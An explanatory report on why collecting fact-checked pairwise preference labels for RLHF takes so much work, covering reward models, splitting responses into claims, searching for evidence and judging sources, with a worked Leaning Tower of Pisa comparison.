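# Why Verifiable Pairwise Preference Feedback Is Labour-Intensive to Collect

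## What a preference comparison asks of an annotator

In a preference comparison, also called a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two language model responses and picks the better one. The annotator is usually a paid contractor, and the recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to rank finished models against one another. Some developers use another model as an AI annotator instead, because people are slow and expensive.

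How long a comparison takes depends on what the annotator has to judge. Reporting an impression takes seconds, but judging which response is more accurate requires finding out what is true, and the annotator can seldom do that from the two responses alone.

### From one prompt to a trained model

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a set of response pairs for testing annotators. One prompt asks what inspired the architecture of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Both responses are fluent and two paragraphs long. They differ on the number of storeys (nine in response A, eight in response B), the height (a planned height of around 60 metres in A, about 56 metres in B) and the cause of the lean, which B attributes to the soil alone, while A lists "possibly sabotage" as a partial cause.

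*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used annotators' preferences to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that is higher for responses the annotators would probably prefer.

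In the last stage the language model answered fresh prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm shifted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. This stage ran through 256,000 responses without any human labels. The annotators' judgement reached the finished model only by way of the reward model. (Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, drops the reward model and trains on the labels themselves. It needs the labels just as much.)

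The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same 73%, since only the gap counts. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who wins from the difference between two players' points.

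Training adjusts the scores so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to it. When the gap is 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B, and the label for B has nearly three times the effect on the scores. This larger effect is sensible if the annotator knew something that the reward model had missed. But the formula has no term for how the annotator chose. A label for B gets the same weight whether the annotator spent twenty minutes with an architectural history or glanced at the opening sentence, and a wrong label also gets full weight.

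*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought this method to modern neural networks, allows for some mistakes. It assumes that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. This accounts for occasional slips, but not for errors that all lean the same way, such as a steady preference for confident prose.

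### Why developers ask for a choice

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents for tasks such as getting a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. People can recognise success at these tasks but cannot write a formula for it in terms of the robot's sensors. So the researchers showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip was better. The contractors took three to five seconds per pair, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

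Language has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert says that no one can write a clear mathematical objective for what people want from a response, so preference labels stand in for it. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and models.

Choosing also tends to be easier than grading. To give a response 4 out of 5, an annotator needs a clear idea of what a 4 is and has to apply it consistently over hundreds of items. A strict annotator and a lenient one will grade the same response differently, but they may well agree on which of two responses is better. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), human raters worked faster and agreed with each other more when they compared items than when they rated them one by one. *Diagnosing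 and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports a similar result for AI annotators judging advice. Two of them agreed on the better response in 87.7% of cases when they compared responses directly, and in 74.6% when they scored each one separately. The direct comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings 73% of the time, against 63–69% for the separate scores.

Christiano and colleagues said only that comparisons were easier "in some domains". A rater can check a caption against its picture without leaving the screen, and a two-second clip of a robot falling over contains everything needed to judge it. To judge the Pisa pair, a rater needs information that the pair doesn't contain.

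### Why factual text eats into the advantage

An annotator comparing two responses does not have to keep a scale in mind, but still has to check the facts. Judging which Pisa response is more accurate means checking both, whereas an absolute grade for accuracy would mean checking only one. Even if A's figure of nine storeys turns out to be wrong, the annotator still has to check B, which may contain two mistakes, or one that matters more.

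An annotator who only needs to pick a winner can save some work by skipping the claims that both responses make, since these claims don't help decide which response is better. In this example, both responses date the start of construction to 1173 and its completion to 1372. The resulting label does not show whether the shared claims are true, and the responses' agreement is poor evidence that they are, because the same model generated both. Lambert makes the general point that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

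Findeis and colleagues say that even relative judgements are hard to get for long factual answers, advanced code and mathematics, from both people and AI annotators. An annotator may easily miss one false statement among many, and may then judge by the quality of the writing instead. For their test set, they had a model write two responses to each of 100 prompts, then changed one to three facts (such as a name, date or number) in one response of each pair while trying to keep the style the same. The unaltered response counted as correct. Three human annotators judged every pair. They called a tie 18% of the time, and when they did choose, they picked the correct response in 76.83% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. If a tie counts as half right, their accuracy was about 72%.

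The pairs were designed to differ in little except accuracy, so annotators had few other grounds for choosing between them. This makes the test severe, and also a fairly clean measure of how much false text people miss when their only task is to pick the better response. Findeis and colleagues suspect time limits and fatigue as causes, though they did not test either.

### Plain preferences and verified comparisons

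A plain preference consists only of a label, such as the letter B for the Pisa pair. A verified comparison is a pairwise comparison whose factual basis someone has checked and recorded, so that a second person could check it again. For the Pisa pair, it may have the same label, but it would also contain the separate claims that the annotator identified in each response and examined, a source passage on the number of storeys, another on the height, a verdict on each claim, and some account of how the verdicts led to the label.

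The closest published example to this dates from 2021, partly because developers now disclose so little. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind them. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions by searching the web and quoting the pages it used. Their annotators first read the question and rejected it if it made no sense. They then read the first answer with its references, rated how trustworthy each reference was, and marked every claim for relevance and for how well the references supported it. After doing the same for the second answer, they compared the two on unsupported information, usefulness and coherence before giving one overall verdict. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, whereas Christiano's contractors spent three to five seconds on a pair of clips.

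Even this procedure did not fully verify claims. Annotators judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, which is a narrower question than whether the claim is true. Nakano and colleagues did not ask them to research the facts themselves, because that would have been "difficult and subjective". Nakano and colleagues concede that this approach rewards a model for choosing references that annotators will find convincing. For most of the project, the steps before the final verdict were also optional in nine out of ten tasks.

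Nakano and colleagues argue that annotators agree more when they judge whether claims are supported rather than whether they are true. Their annotators agreed 73% of the time, while Ouyang's, who had no such procedure, agreed 72.6% of the time. The two projects used different questions and may have counted ties differently, so the similar rates prove little, but they give no sign that careful checking makes annotators agree more on the final choice. One reason is that the final choice depends on more than facts.

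### What a check can settle

Some properties of a response can be checked without relying on the annotator's judgement. Anyone can look up the number of storeys in a building, run a program's tests, or redo a sum. In such cases developers can sometimes do without an annotator. Lambert describes creating preference pairs automatically by matching a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, or a poem whose sentences all start with the letter g, as the prompt demanded, with one that breaks this rule.

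There is no way to verify whether a poem is good. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. An annotator can give reasons for an answer, and a second annotator can reject all of them without either being mistaken. For some material, annotators may not even have a preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorts exchanges by whether people could plausibly hold a stable view of them. People could hold one about how a model should discuss Kanye West, but not about a greeting answered with another greeting. If annotators contradict themselves over such an exchange, they most likely had no preference to begin with.

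Most responses have both kinds of property, and the annotator's single choice has to cover accuracy, usefulness, safety and style together. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, includes the short justifications that annotators wrote for their choices. Words related to correctness appear in 49.4% of them, words related to coherence in 49.5%, and words related to length in 31.2%. These are keyword counts, and an annotator who writes "more accurate" may not have looked anything up. But they show that correctness is one of several considerations and often goes unmentioned. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) adds the annotator's own expertise, values and cultural background as further influences on the choice.

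Someone has to decide how much weight each quality gets, and the label depends on that decision as well as on the facts. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Under the evaluation instructions, a much more helpful response could still win if it was only slightly less truthful and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. Suppose response A explains a tower's architecture far better than response B but gets the number of storeys wrong. Two annotators who had checked the same facts perfectly could still give opposite labels while both following their instructions.

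Some developers collect more detail. In evaluations of Cohere's model *Command A* (2025), annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, could tick common faults, and then compared the responses on a five-point scale, from one being "much better" to the other being "much better". The separate scores bring back part of the grading work that comparisons were supposed to avoid. The extra detail often goes unused. Nakano and colleagues, for example, trained on the final verdict alone after finding that predicting some of the other annotations did not significantly improve the reward model.

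### Three views of what annotators supply

Whether this checking is worth paying for depends on what the label is meant to be. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities that developers tend to conflate.

On the first view, extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time for, and a designer who disagrees with a label can overrule it. Coyne puts InstructGPT here because Ouyang and colleagues state openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened contractors partly by how often the contractors agreed with the researchers. On the second view, annotators provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes, so a designer who disagrees has a reason to reconsider. On the third view, authority, annotators who represent the wider population have some standing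 to decide how a model should behave, and disagreement among them doesn't mean that any of them is wrong.

Coyne argues that which view applies depends on the question. A chatbot's tone is mostly for its designers to decide. Judging what counts as offensive requires evidence about a community's standards, and judging whether a model has the right dose of a medicine requires evidence about a fact. Deciding whether a model should take sides in a political controversy requires authority. Coyne therefore recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities, each with its own way of choosing and testing annotators, whereas an ordinary preference label combines them in a single judgment.

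Verification matters most when a label is meant as evidence about a fact. A label offered as evidence about the Pisa tower, for example, is only as good as the annotator's access to the facts about the tower. Verification matters less when the label is a vote, which counts because of who cast it, whether or not the voter did any research. A label that extends the designers' judgement only has to match what they would have said, but if the designers want the truth, they will want annotators to check the facts.

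Hiring more annotators is a weak substitute. If three people are each right 77% of the time, their majority is right about 87% of the time when they err independently, but only 77% of the time when all three go by the same polished prose.

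## Splitting a response into claims

Before annotators can check a response, they have to decide what counts as one thing to check. A whole response is too large a unit because it can be partly true, and a single sentence often has the same problem.

In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI for short biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, then split the biographies into claims, which they call atomic facts. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of them mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it did not. An annotator who marks such a sentence true or false gets part of it wrong. A "partly supported" label helps little, because annotators may disagree about when it applies. A strict rule that fails any text containing an error gives the same score of zero to a biography that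 is two-thirds right and one that is one-tenth right.

Smaller units also make graders more consistent. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had two AI graders mark sampled claims and sentences as correct or incorrect. The graders agreed on 89–92% of claims but only 82–85% of sentences.

### The FActScore formula

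FActScore is the share of a response's claims that a chosen source supports:

f(y) = (claims in response y that the source supports) / (all claims in response y)

A biography scores 70% if 21 of its 30 claims are supported. A model's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't count. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and passages in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these conditions, and they say the method does not suit nuanced or debatable material. Even with biographies, annotators sometimes disagreed over verdicts. The assumption of equal importance causes the most trouble when comparing two responses.

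The biographies averaged 111 to 155 words and 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model, or about one claim for every four words. An annotator comparing two ChatGPT biographies would have to work through about 70 claims.

### From text to a list of claims

Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT to split each sentence into claims, which human annotators then revised. A claim such as "he won it in 2015" cannot be looked up on its own, so someone has to put back the names, dates and other context.

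Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a small language model to turn chatbot answers into claims for a Japanese test set. The model split each sentence, replaced pronouns and incomplete names, and restored relations of time, cause and comparison lost in the splitting. It then added background that the response had left unstated and checked that each claim was concrete enough to verify.

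A sentence can be ambiguous even in context. If a response credits AI with advances in energy and farming at two companies, it may mean that both companies made both advances, or that each made one. Claimify, the splitting system Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) present in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, discards a sentence if readers would be unlikely to agree on its meaning. An annotator comparing two responses can't discard sentences as freely, because one of them may contain the error that decides the comparison.

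Opinions, advice and rhetorical flourishes have to be removed, since no source can confirm or refute them. Recognising them takes practice. Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators familiar with language processing mark which sentences in Microsoft Copilot's answers contained a factual claim. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 in a first practice round and 0.72 on the final data. In the sample used for evaluation, 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim.

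A filter that is too strict removes claims that matter. SAFE, a successor to FActScore that is not limited to biographies, discards claims it classifies as irrelevant to the prompt. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites a criticism that this step also discards many claims that could be checked. Findeis and colleagues based their fact-checking tool on SAFE but left out this filter, reasoning that any false statement can matter in a comparison.

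The last step is to remove duplicates, so that a response is not credited or penalised twice for the same fact. Exact repeats are rare. Metropolitansky and Larson found only 452 among 73,681 claims. Paraphrases are harder to spot. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for a claim list: it contains no near-paraphrases, each claim makes at most one assertion, the list covers the whole sentence, and every person or thing named in the sentence appears in the list.

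### The Leaning Tower of Pisa, claim by claim

The table below applies these steps to the Pisa responses from Findeis and colleagues. It covers three sentences of response A (85 words) and four of response B (83 words), all about the tower's dimensions, construction and lean. A dash means the claim is absent from that passage.

| Response A | Response B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The planned height was about 60 metres | The tower is about 56 metres tall | Different, but both could be true |
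| The tower has nine storeys | The tower has eight storeys | **Conflict** |
| The nine include the bell chamber | The eight include the bell chamber | Same way of counting |
| – | The tower has seven bells | Only in B |
| – | The bells are at the top | Only in B |
| – | Construction began in 1173 | Only in B's passage; A gives the same date elsewhere |
| Work stopped several times | Work stopped several times | Same |
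| Wars with rival city-states interrupted the work | Wars interrupted the work | Same, with more detail in A |
| – | The tilt also interrupted the work | Only in B |
| The interruptions delayed completion | – | Only in A |
| The tower was complete in 1372 | The tower was complete in 1372 | Same |
| – | Workers installed the last bell in 1377 | Only in B |
| The lean began during construction | The lean began early in construction | Compatible |
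| The lean began at the third storey | – | Only in A |
| An unstable foundation caused the lean | Unstable soil under the foundation caused the lean | Same |
| – | The builders did not deal with the soil adequately | Only in B |
| Sabotage may have contributed to the lean | – | Only in A |
| The tower has columns and arches | – | Only in A's passage; B mentions columns and arcades elsewhere |
| The columns and arches echo the cathedral's design | – | Only in A |
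| The cathedral is next to the tower | – | Only in A's passage; B says so elsewhere |
| The cathedral's name is Santa Maria Assunta | – | Only in A |

This gives 15 claims for A and 14 for B. Producing the list took some interpretation. In A, the words "which started in the third story" grammatically refer to the construction, but a tower can't be built from the third storey up, so the table lists them as a claim about the lean. The list leaves out B's closing remark about the resilience of medieval engineering, since no source could confirm or refute it. It keeps A's claim that the arches echo the cathedral, though another annotator might call that an opinion.

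The responses contradict each other outright in only one row, the number of storeys. Both count the bell chamber, so different ways of counting can't explain why one says nine and the other eight, and at least one figure must be wrong. The heights differ because A gives the planned height and B the height as built, which the annotator has to notice to avoid recording a second conflict.

The responses agree or are compatible in six rows, so the twelve claims in those rows don't help to pick a winner. Of the remaining seventeen, four concern the height and the storeys, and thirteen appear in only one response. Comparing the responses doesn't show whether any of those thirteen is false. For example, B's account of the soil does not rule out sabotage. Findeis and colleagues list B as the correct choice but do not mark which facts they changed in A. The nine storeys and the sabotage are plausible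 candidates, but an annotator would need outside evidence to confirm either.

### How much correction machine splitting needs

In 2023, people still had to correct much of the splitting. Min and colleagues' annotators divided InstructGPT's claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the model more often split too finely. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) reports that its own researchers, when annotating ten documents, found it hard to reach high agreement on how to split them.

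Newer models do better. In Bouchard and colleagues' study, two authors checked 410 machine-made claims from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and another 3 were missing from the list. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones, because most of the 2023 corrections concerned the size of the claims, which this check did not cover. The material (biographies, science and geography) was also fairly easy to split.

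Omissions are a bigger problem in denser text. *ReqGenX* (2026) reports on models that split software requirements documents into single statements. In most cases, fewer than 3% of the statements lacked support in the source. However, the statements covered only 89–94% of the source content for the best-preserved set of documents and 76–87% for the next best. Omissions are also harder for a reviewer to catch than misstatements, since finding them means rereading the response rather than just the list.

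Models also fail to filter out some claims that people can't check. Niwa and colleagues used a model to check whether every claim was verifiable, yet human annotators judged 175 of the 1,913 claims in the final set (9.1%) impossible to evaluate. The researchers had already removed another 20 as unintelligible. A larger model might have made fewer of these mistakes.

Carefully reviewing a list of claims is a sizeable job in itself. Under the guideline in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), reviewers judge whether each claim is faithful to its sentence and whether it expresses one complete piece of information. For each sentence, they also judge whether the claims cover all of it and whether any are redundant. The seven Pisa sentences and their 29 claims would require 72 such judgements before anyone looked up a fact. For *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators reviewed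 1,168 machine-extracted facts, with two people on each fact. They completed facts that lacked context and added any that were missing. The researchers had deliberately picked responses that machines often split badly.

### How far to split

Splitting has no natural stopping point. In Metropolitansky and Larson's example, the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags splits into one claim for each state, but also into the claims that at least one state has a ban and that California exists. A's sentence about the wars could likewise produce the claims that Pisa had rivals and that it fought them. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore don't require claims to be atomic, meaning impossible to divide further. They require only that the claims follow from the response, cover everything checkable in it, and keep the context they need.

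The choice has a large effect on the workload. On one collection of Copilot answers, the four methods that Metropolitansky and Larson compared produced very different numbers of claims:

| Method | Claims | Share that followed from the response | Share of checkable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
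| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore saved work partly by missing almost half of the checkable content. DnD missed little, but it extracted claims from nearly every sentence, including 97% of those in which human annotators had found no factual claim. Claimify covered about as much as SAFE with just over half as many claims, so many of SAFE's extra claims were avoidable.

Splitting a text into more claims does not reliably make the final verdicts more accurate. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of splitting. The FActScore prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and scored 65.5% on accuracy (macro-F1). The DyDecomp method produced 1.7 claims and scored 65.9%, while the researchers' own method produced 8.1 and scored 71.8%. DyDecomp used different models, so its score isn't directly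 comparable, but the results suggest that a text can be split too finely as well as too coarsely. The researchers argue that the right claim size depends on who or what checks the claims, and they trained their splitter to suit a particular verification model. A human annotator might sensibly stop splitting when a single passage can settle each claim.

Splitting a response into more claims also creates more chances for error. If an annotator has an independent 95% chance of judging each claim correctly, the chance of judging all 29 Pisa claims correctly is about 23%.

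### Where splitting fails

Taking a claim out of its sentence can change its meaning. Suppose a response says that John Smith defended government regulation in a podcast about electric cars, and the splitter reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations". An annotator may then find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and mark the claim false, although the response was right. In another example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a description of Stephen Miller as the architect of an immigration policy is reduced to "Miller has been described as an architect". A search finds a John Miller who designs buildings, and the claim is accepted based on evidence about the wrong person.

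Such claims can look complete, so Metropolitansky and Larson tested them by searching twice, once for the claim as extracted and once for a version with as much context as possible. For around a fifth of the claims from every method, the two searches led to different verdicts, or the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. Bouchard and colleagues read their claims instead, and found only 3% that could not stand alone. The two studies used different material, but the gap suggests that reading through a list of claims misses much of this problem.

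Other claims depend on a false one. A biography of the singer Ylona Garcia named a television programme and said that she had appeared in it. Wikipedia did not support the claim that she appeared in it, so whether the programme exists no longer mattered. Min and colleagues had annotators label such claims irrelevant, and the published scores count them against the response. Annotators must therefore check some claims before others, and one mistake may count several times. If A is wrong about the nine storeys, it is also wrong that the nine include the bell chamber. Suppose the sabotage is false too and everything else in the passage is true. A then scores 12 out of 15, or 80%. Merging the two claims about storeys would raise the same response's score to 12 out of 14, or 86%.

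True claims can also combine into a false account. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a model-written biography of Dick Hanley that gives the birth date of a swimmer and the death date of an American football figure with the same name. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the FActScore is 100%, but the person described never existed. Chiang and Lee propose grouping the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checking the whole group against that person's page alone. Under this rule, the score of a biography that merged three men named John Hemming fell from 100% to 71%. For two of the models they tested, scores dropped by 8% to 16%. Annotators have more work under this rule because they have to consider the pages of everyone with the name, an average of 4.6 people in this dataset.

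The order of events can mislead in a similar way. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025), researchers had a model break a true text into events, shuffle them, and write them up as a fluent new account. Each event is still true by itself, but the story is false because readers infer causes from the order. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes more generally that a sound claim can still mislead through what readers infer from it. The survey found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. Annotators therefore have to reread the whole response even after checking every claim.

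Splitting also achieves little unless each claim has its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, divided 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators marked the sentences in news articles that bore on each claim. Splitting helped a model judge the rumours when each claim came with its own evidence. When the researchers instead repeated the evidence for the whole rumour after each claim, splitting brought no improvement and often made the judgements worse. Using one set of sources for every claim in a response would save work, but it may also cancel the benefit of splitting.

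### Why a count of true claims does not pick the better response

Even if annotators list every claim and judge each one correctly, they may still not know which response is better, because some claims matter much more than others. Niwa and colleagues had annotators label each claim by its role in answering the question. Responses contained an average of 11.3 claims. Only 25% of the claims answered the question directly, while 65% gave related information and 9% were irrelevant.

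One of their questions is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, which it is. A response that says callers must pay, then gives ten correct details about the emergency services, would have 10 true claims out of 11, or 91%. A second response that correctly says the call is free but gets two of its ten details wrong would score 82%. Most people with a sick relative would still be better off with the second response.

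Length complicates the count further. Min and colleagues estimated that two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, were both about 40% accurate. Alpaca's biographies averaged 17 claims and Vicuna's 46, so Alpaca's had roughly 7 true and 10 false claims, while Vicuna's had 18 true and 27 false. The models tie on percentage, but Vicuna makes more true claims and Alpaca makes fewer false ones, so which biography is better depends on how much harm a false statement does to the reader.

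The percentage also doesn't measure what a response leaves out. Min and colleagues show a largely accurate biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but never explains how she got back into it. A model can raise its score by writing less, so they recommend reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate alongside the score.

The fact-checking tool built by Findeis and colleagues marks each claim with a tick or a cross. A language model then takes both marked lists and the two responses as input and chooses between the responses, with no formula for weighing the claims. A human annotator with the same lists would also have to weigh the claims.

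## Finding evidence and reaching a verdict on each claim

Response A in the Pisa pair claims that the tower has nine storeys. To check this, an annotator must write a search query, choose which pages to open, decide which to trust, and find a passage that gives the number. The annotator then decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If two pages count the storeys differently, the annotator has to search again. For *Factcheck-Bench*, a test set of ChatGPT answers with a verdict on every claim, finding and judging evidence took more time and patience than any other step.

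### The Factcheck-Bench procedure

The project avoided crowd workers. Its ten annotators were master's and PhD students, postdocs and professors who knew fact-checking. They worked in pairs, with 22 responses per pair, and went through three stages:

1. Split each response into claims and mark the ones worth checking.
2. Judge the evidence for each claim, and correct the claims that are false.
3. Merge the corrected claims back into a readable response.

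At each stage the two partners worked alone, then compared results and tried to resolve any differences through discussion. A third person joined the discussions about evidence to catch mistakes. The team dropped any case that was still in dispute.

Before the second stage, a program wrote queries, ran them through Google and selected about five passages for each claim. More than half of the passages were irrelevant, but the rest provided enough evidence for a verdict on 439 of the 661 claims worth checking. Annotators had to search by hand for evidence on the other 222.

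Those 222 claims included 76 of the 159 false claims (48%) but only 125 of the 472 true ones (26%). One likely reason is that a true fact usually appears on some page, while nobody has had a reason to refute an error that a model has just made up. False claims should often decide a comparison, so the claims that matter most tend to need the most searching.

### Writing the query

Searching online to check a claim can make a false claim look true. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to judge popular news articles within two days of publication. They used the most common verdict among six professional fact-checkers as the reference label. Encouraging people to search online raised their chance of rating a false or misleading article as true by 5.7 percentage points, an increase of 19%.

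In a second experiment, people judged an article, searched online, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false". The effect was about as large when new participants judged the same articles three to six months later. *Online search is more likely to lead students to validate true news* (2023) reports a similar problem with headlines. Before searching, 96% of its participants recognised the false headlines as false, but searching moved 19% towards believing them.

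Aslett and colleagues attribute much of the effect to "data voids", topics for which a search returns little except unreliable pages. Low-quality sites copy one another's stories and repeat distinctive phrases that reputable outlets don't use. A query containing such a phrase returns the copies, which look like independent confirmation.

Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, examined 765 queries from one of these experiments, all about misleading articles. About 46% came from people who ended up believing the article. These people borrowed more words from the headline and ran fewer queries than people who recognised the article as misleading (1.53 on average, against 1.82). Later queries tended to return more reliable news sites. These are correlations, and people who were already suspicious may have searched harder.

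A data void is less likely with a chatbot's claim than with a rumour that is already circulating, because few websites will have copied a wrong number of storeys that a model has just invented. A neutral query, "how many storeys does the Leaning Tower of Pisa have", is still safer, since adding "nine" favours pages that contain the word.

Niwa and colleagues drew their questions from misleading information on Japanese social media and had a language model write the search queries. They told it to use expressions likely to appear in government releases, news articles and official statistics, which steers the search away from the rumour's wording.

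### Deciding which sources count

For their dataset, JSFactCheckBench, Niwa and colleagues limited annotators to 1,397 web domains that outside institutions vet, including those of government bodies, universities, companies, newspapers and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly. They excluded two fact-checking sites, whose articles might already contain the verdict, and all PDF files, because reading documents of dozens of pages would have cost too much. Excluding PDFs must have removed some good evidence, since official reports and scientific papers are often in that format.

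The dataset covers 1,913 claims from 170 responses to 85 questions. For each claim, the researchers took the top 30 search results and kept up to ten pages from approved domains, with an average of 9.42. Three professional annotators each read the question and the full response, then went through the pages in order and stopped once they could decide. They recorded a verdict, how important the claim was to the question, and the page and passage they based the verdict on. All three worked from the same pages, so their verdicts could not differ because one of them had searched better.

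There were 10,011 different candidate pages, and the annotators cited 667 of them (7%). They won't have opened all the others, but they had to pass over many pages to find each useful one.

Min and colleagues tested how much FActScore misses by relying on Wikipedia alone. They took 30 claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people and that Wikipedia did not support, and searched the whole web for evidence. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that was listed on Google Books.

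Without an approved list, annotators need another way to tell which sources to trust. In a 2022 project, *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn looked for a written procedure that would keep false claims from passing, drawing on guides for fact-checkers and reference librarians. These guides generally treat major news organisations as credible on current events but less so on science or history. For scientific claims, they recommend specialist encyclopaedias or meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

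Dunn then tried to get false claims past a series of increasingly strict rules. Some passed a rule requiring one reputable source, and some still passed when Dunn tightened the definition of "reputable" or required several sources. The strictest rule required several reputable sources plus another that the evaluator had found independently. Even this rule let through the claim that scientists have conclusively shown that precognition (paranormal knowledge of future events) exists.

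The apparent support came from a dictionary of the unexplained, a CBC news article, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and two books by academics at respectable institutions. Insisting on meta-analyses would not have helped, because some report small positive effects. Dunn suspects that believers in the paranormal use the word "precognition" more than sceptics do, so a search for it mostly finds their work. The result resembles a data void, except that the sources look reputable.

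Dunn chose claims meant to break the rules, and counted a source as supportive whenever a reader could reasonably take it that way. The test therefore shows that a strict rule can fail, but not how often it would fail on ordinary claims. A careful annotator might also have rejected this claim because mixed research can't justify the word "conclusively", but noticing that requires reading the passage closely, whatever its source.

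### Judging the passage

*Factcheck-Bench* classifies a passage as supporting a claim, partially supporting it, refuting it or being irrelevant to it. Suppose a response claims that Elon Musk is the founder, chief executive and chief engineer of SpaceX. A passage that mentions only his role as chief executive partially supports this claim, since it doesn't address the other two roles. A passage refutes a claim only if it clearly states something incompatible with it. If the passages for one claim conflict, annotators weigh the reliability of the sources and look for more evidence.

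Annotators have to interpret many passages before they can label them. Suppose Response A says the Pisa tower has nine storeys, counting the bell chamber, and a page describes the tower as having seven storeys and a belfry. The page contradicts Response A, but an annotator has to add the belfry to the seven storeys to see this. Someone who searches the page for "nine" would find nothing and might mark it irrelevant.

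A passage can also cover less ground than the claim. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SciFact, an older dataset of scientific claims. SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind this label found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it discussed a rare mutation that other research has linked to a higher risk. Huang and colleagues examined 29 SciFact labels that their automated fact-checker disputed. In 12 cases, the passage recorded as evidence did not justify the label.

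Annotators sometimes reject a claim because a page does not mention it. One chatbot biography claimed that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her Wikipedia page does not mention the film, and the film's page does not mention her. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, and seven were of this kind. To reject such a claim, an annotator has to read the whole page and judge whether it would have mentioned the fact if it were true.

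Two careful annotators could read the same pages and record different verdicts, because projects have different rules for claims that the sources don't mention. FActScore labels a claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention "not supported", the same label it uses for a claim that Wikipedia contradicts. JSFactCheckBench labels an unmentioned claim "not enough information", unless the claim is negative, for example that Japan's weather agency has not announced something. Annotators mark that claim as supported if none of the candidate pages mentions such an announcement.

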